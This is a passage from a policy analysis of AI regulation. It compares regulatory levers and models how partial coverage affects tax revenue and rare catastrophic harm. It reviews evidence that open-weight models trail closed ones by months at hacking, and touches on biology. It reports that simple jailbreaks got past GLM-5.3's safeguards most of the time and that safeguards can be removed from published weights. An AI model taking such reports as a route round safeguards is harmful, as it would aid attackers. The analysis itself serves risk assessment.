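In this table, "firms" are companies that run models for their own use, and "hosts" are companies that sell the output.

| Lever | Households | Firms | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and location checks | Almost none, unless they cover gaming computers | Those with data-centre chips | Most large hosts in participating countries |
| Equipment levy | Anyone buying a new computer, including people who never run a model | New servers, easily checked from invoices | New servers |
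| Customer checks by cloud companies | Only people who rent machines | Only firms that rent machines | Only hosts that rent machines |
| Data-centre electricity tax (H.R. 10102) | None | Those using large data centres; small sites are exempt | Large domestic sites, but not foreign ones |
| Power to block releases | Delays access to new domestic models; existing copies remain | Same as for households | Same as for households |
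| Export controls | Little effect after publication | Limits foreign firms' access to chips and closed models | Same as for firms, and can restrict foreign customers |
| Duties on download sites | Deter casual users | Deter firms that want to obey the law | Deter registered hosts |
| Limits on corporate and government use | None | Strong for government suppliers and large companies | Strong, through lost customers |
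| Disclosure of Chinese models | None | Companies that know and admit what they run | Companies that know and admit what they offer |
| Offence of possessing a model | Covers everyone on paper, but police would find few | Strong deterrent | Strong deterrent inside the country |
| Liability for harm | Weak if the person can't pay | Strong for firms with assets or insurance | Strong inside the country |
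| Tax on profits | None | All profitable firms, however they run the model | Profitable hosts only |
| General consumption tax | Whatever the household buys | What the firm sells to consumers | What the host sells to consumers |

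## Is partial coverage enough?

Partial coverage is enough for a tax and probably for most everyday harms, but it may not be enough to prevent a rare disaster. A token tax still collects money from everyone who keeps buying tokens. A safety rule can fail even if very few people switch to running models at home, because those few may include the people most likely to do serious damage.

### Revenue and common harms

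Suppose people spend $100 billion a year on hosted AI and a 10% tax raises $10 billion. If a tenth of that spending moves to self-hosting, the government collects $9 billion. People who switch because of the tax pay up to 10% more than the pre-tax hosted price to run their own models. If they pay 5% more on average, the switching wastes $500 million. The government could still raise $10 billion by increasing the rate to about 11.1%, though a few more people would then switch.

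When some customers switch to running models at home, a government can raise the tax rate on the remaining sales to offset the lost revenue. Tightening a safety rule doesn't compensate in the same way, because stricter checks on the remaining customers, however many there are, don't affect anyone who has left.

Many common harms happen to people who never tried to avoid a safeguard, such as a patient who gets bad medical advice or a lonely teenager whose chatbot encourages self-harm. Most of these people will keep using a popular hosted service. If 95% of use stays hosted and providers prevent 80% of the harm there, total harm falls by 76%. Fraud is harder to prevent this way because fraudsters have a reason to leave hosted services, and a small local model is often good enough for them.

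### When a few people cause most of the harm

Whether a rule works depends on how much of the harm moves, which can be very different from how much of the use moves:

share of harm that remains = *m* + (1 − *m*) × (1 − *e*)

Here *m* is the share of expected harm that comes from people who leave, and *e* is the share of harm that providers prevent among those who stay.

In a hypothetical example, a million users cause $20 million of common harm a year. A hundred of them also want to commit a severe attack. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year, and a success would do $10 billion of damage, so the expected cost of severe attacks is $100 million a year. Providers' controls prevent 90% of both kinds of harm, and 5% of users, or 50,000 people, move to self-hosting.

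| Case | Common harm | Severe harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | $20 million | $100 million | $120 million |
| Controls, and nobody moves | $2 million | $10 million | $12 million |
| Controls, and a random 5% move | $2.9 million | $14.5 million | $17.4 million |
| Controls, and the 5% who move include 80 of the 100 attackers | $2.9 million | $82 million | $84.9 million |

In the last case, the controls cover 95% of users but prevent only 29% of the harm. The 80 attackers are 0.16% of the people who moved, so no survey of self-hosting would detect them. The averages also don't show that, even without controls, 99 years in 100 would pass without an attack.

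The last case assumes that the attackers' own model is as useful to them as the hosted one. If it gave them only a quarter of the hosted model's chance of success, the total would fall from $84.9 million to $24.9 million. The example also assumes that all of the danger comes from AI. If the attackers could do nearly as well with textbooks and ordinary hacking tools, the controls would never have prevented much.

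### How far open models trail at hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually need ten years' experience. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models from February. AISI also runs "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in that attack as a closed model from November 2025. AISI estimates from these two results that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

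The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result with different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also finds that the model's hacking ability matches that of a closed model from February.

Epoch AI's cyber index combines the results of many tests. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap between open and closed models at six to seven months. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind that estimate. GLM-5.3, the best open model in October, scored 160, while two closed models from March and April scored 157 and 162, and the leaders scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

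By December, the best open model was much stronger. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that, on three new, better-defended networks, the model did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June.

| Test | Open model | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
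| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, several hacking tests | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3, as of October 2026 | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, three new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights in November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | About 5 months |

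Part of the difference comes from how the testers count. AISI compares release dates, while Epoch counts back from October, some weeks after GLM-5.3 came out.

The gap could also be wider than most tests suggest. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests with results on private ones that developers can't prepare for, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as wide as public tests suggest. But that comparison covers general ability and may not hold for hacking. In April, CAISI put another open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind overall, twice the average lag that Epoch AI found for the best open models in early 2026.

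A few months can make a large difference to what a model can do. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks the leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, if the best closed model could handle a task that takes an expert ten hours, a model four months behind could handle a task of about five and a half hours, and one seven months behind a task of about three and a half. Newer closed models have since improved faster than this estimate.

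None of these tests measures real attacks. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that an earlier Kimi model completed The Last Ones simulation in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The two institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. But the simulation had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers had deliberately included.

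### Who can run the strongest open models?

The open models that do best on these tests are far too large for a home computer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) calls Kimi K3.1 Pro "3T-class", meaning roughly 3 trillion weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives 2.8 trillion for the model it builds on. At 4 bits each, 2.8 trillion weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, more than five times the memory of a $12,300 workstation. Someone who wants to own hardware that can run a model this large needs a data-centre server that costs at least $300,000.

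Renting is much cheaper. A server with eight B300 processors costs its owner about $23 an hour to buy and run, so a criminal group could afford to rent one for a week even at a substantial mark-up. CAISI ran its own copy of GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips in the cloud. But a group that rents machines, or buys tokens from a paid host, leaves a record with the seller.

The hardware therefore limits who can use the strongest open models without anyone noticing. For now, it excludes nearly all individuals, but not governments or rich criminal gangs, which can buy their own servers.

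Coverage therefore depends on how new an ability is. Sellers' controls cover the newest abilities almost completely, because only a few companies have the weights. Some months later, anyone with a large server can get those abilities without a seller, and eventually so can anyone with a good gaming computer.

### The thinner evidence on biology

AISI's comparison of open and closed models covers only hacking. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but it measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did and fewer than other Chinese models.

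SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, ran a larger test of the same kind on 52 models and reported the results in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. The models refused anywhere from under 10% of dangerous questions to almost all of them, and no open-weight model came close to the top of that range.

A model's refusals are a poor guide to how dangerous it is. It may answer a question but get it wrong, and anyone who has its weights can remove its safeguards. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a science newsletter, describes two papers as showing that refusals in this field reveal "almost nothing".

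In April, SecureBio found that a test version of the closed model GPT-5.5 beat every human expert's score on SecureBio's biology knowledge tests. The results on practical, multi-step tasks were strong but less conclusive. If open models trail closed ones by as much in biology as in hacking, an open model would reach that level around the end of 2026. That date is a guess, because a developer can leave dangerous biology out of a model's training. A high score on a knowledge test also doesn't give anyone materials, equipment or laboratory skill.

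### The case for controls before release

Anthropic gives the clearest account of how open release can undo restricted access. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. It also reports that five months after the announcement, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind and no meaningful safeguards against misuse.

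In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and none worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison. Still, AISI and CAISI also found that recent Chinese open models would help with hacking tasks, and Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models for hacking ability.

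Some people want controls before release because a seller's controls don't work afterwards. AISI notes that developers permanently lose these controls when they publish the weights, though it doesn't call for a ban and says open models bring "real benefits". But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, as saying that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

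### The case that the added risk is manageable

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that the warnings about Mythos were exaggerated. Lambert wrote in early autumn that if its weights had leaked in April, there would have been more security incidents, but the world would have been "more or less fine". Lambert expected a leak to speed up existing trends, not to suddenly change the level of danger. GLM-5.3 was a good test of this view, since it had about the same abilities and had been public for over a month with little visible effect.

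A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which people in the industry named "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it. Lambert writes that "fine" may have been the wrong word for an expensive period in which the whole industry has to change how it works with software.

Supporters of open models also think these models help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can help fend off millions more. Supporters also value open models for privacy, for research (including some of AISI's), and for the assurance that no provider can change or withdraw a model halfway through a project.

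Competition lowers the price of hacking with AI. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A small company could save money by using the cheaper, less capable models to look for weaknesses in its own network, but attackers would save just as much by using them.

Developers can also make a model less dangerous before they publish it. According to Maier, Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. But AISI found the model as good as Claude Mythos 5 at attacking networks, so it still had plenty of hacking ability.

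### The facts in dispute

Both sides accept that open models catch up within months and that nobody can recall them. They disagree about how much real harm follows when a model does better on hacking tests. Lambert points out that finding a flaw is only one step of an attack, and that several other things have to go right before anyone gets hurt. Tests on simulated networks partly address this point because they cover the whole chain of steps, and an open model has completed one such chain. They don't fully address it because nobody is defending the networks.

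Black October doesn't settle whether partial coverage is enough. Defenders disclose vulnerabilities to get them fixed, so a surge of disclosures could show that defence is working, but it could also be an early sign of many more attacks. The number of disclosures doesn't show who used AI or whether their model was open. Investigators could narrow the dispute by recording, for each serious attack, which model the attacker used and whether it was hosted.

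The two sides also disagree about who gains more from the same tool. Papadatos argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. It shows that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in Firefox after developers had published the fixes but before users had received them. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers until people install it. Delangue's example shows that a capable technology company can defend itself with an open model, but it is little evidence that a hospital with two IT staff could do the same.

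Lambert's best evidence, that GLM-5.3 was public for weeks without a catastrophe, carries some weight for hacking, because attacks are frequent and a large increase should show up fairly soon. The same argument is very weak for biology. Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons* cites a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which experts thought AI could raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. These figures are only opinions, but if they are right, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher one, so a decade without one would hardly help anyone tell which risk was the real one.

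### What a few months can buy

AISI calls the lag "preparation time", because defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. How much the time is worth depends on how quickly fixes reach users:

flaws closed in time = *r* × (*L* − *d*)

Here *r* is the number of flaws that defenders find each month, *L* is their lead in months, and *d* is the number of months from finding a flaw to users installing the fix. Suppose defenders find 150 serious flaws a month and fixes take two months to reach users. With a five-month lead, defenders close 450 flaws in time, and with a seven-month lead they close 750. Getting fixes installed a month sooner helps as much as delaying the open model by a month, and a government can help speed up fixes without controlling any AI model, for example by paying for hospitals to update their systems.

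The lead helps only defenders who have access to the stronger model. Project Glasswing chose its participants, and they may not include a small clinic or a volunteer who maintains free software. Many such defenders benefit indirectly when someone else repairs the software they use, but an open model may be the best tool they can get for checking their own systems, which is one of the better arguments for releasing one.

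Each new closed model also gives defenders another period to prepare before open models match it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two closed models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. Kimi K3.1 Pro hasn't completed that network. Defenders have perhaps half a year to prepare for an open model that can, if the lag between closed and open models holds. A company that doesn't use that time gets no benefit from the lag, because open models keep improving even when they stay the same number of months behind.

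Delay works differently in biology because a software update can't protect a population. OpenAI has given GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, to vetted biodefence partners first, but vaccines and disease monitoring take years to build. DNA screening can provide some protection sooner. Companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences, whichever model the customer used and wherever it ran, and Longterm Wiki reports that improved screening now catches 97% of threats. The surveyed experts estimate the extra risk at 1.2 percentage points a year, so a six-month delay would avoid about a 0.6% chance of an epidemic. That chance is small, but the loss would be enormous, and the delay is worth more if governments use it to make screening universal.
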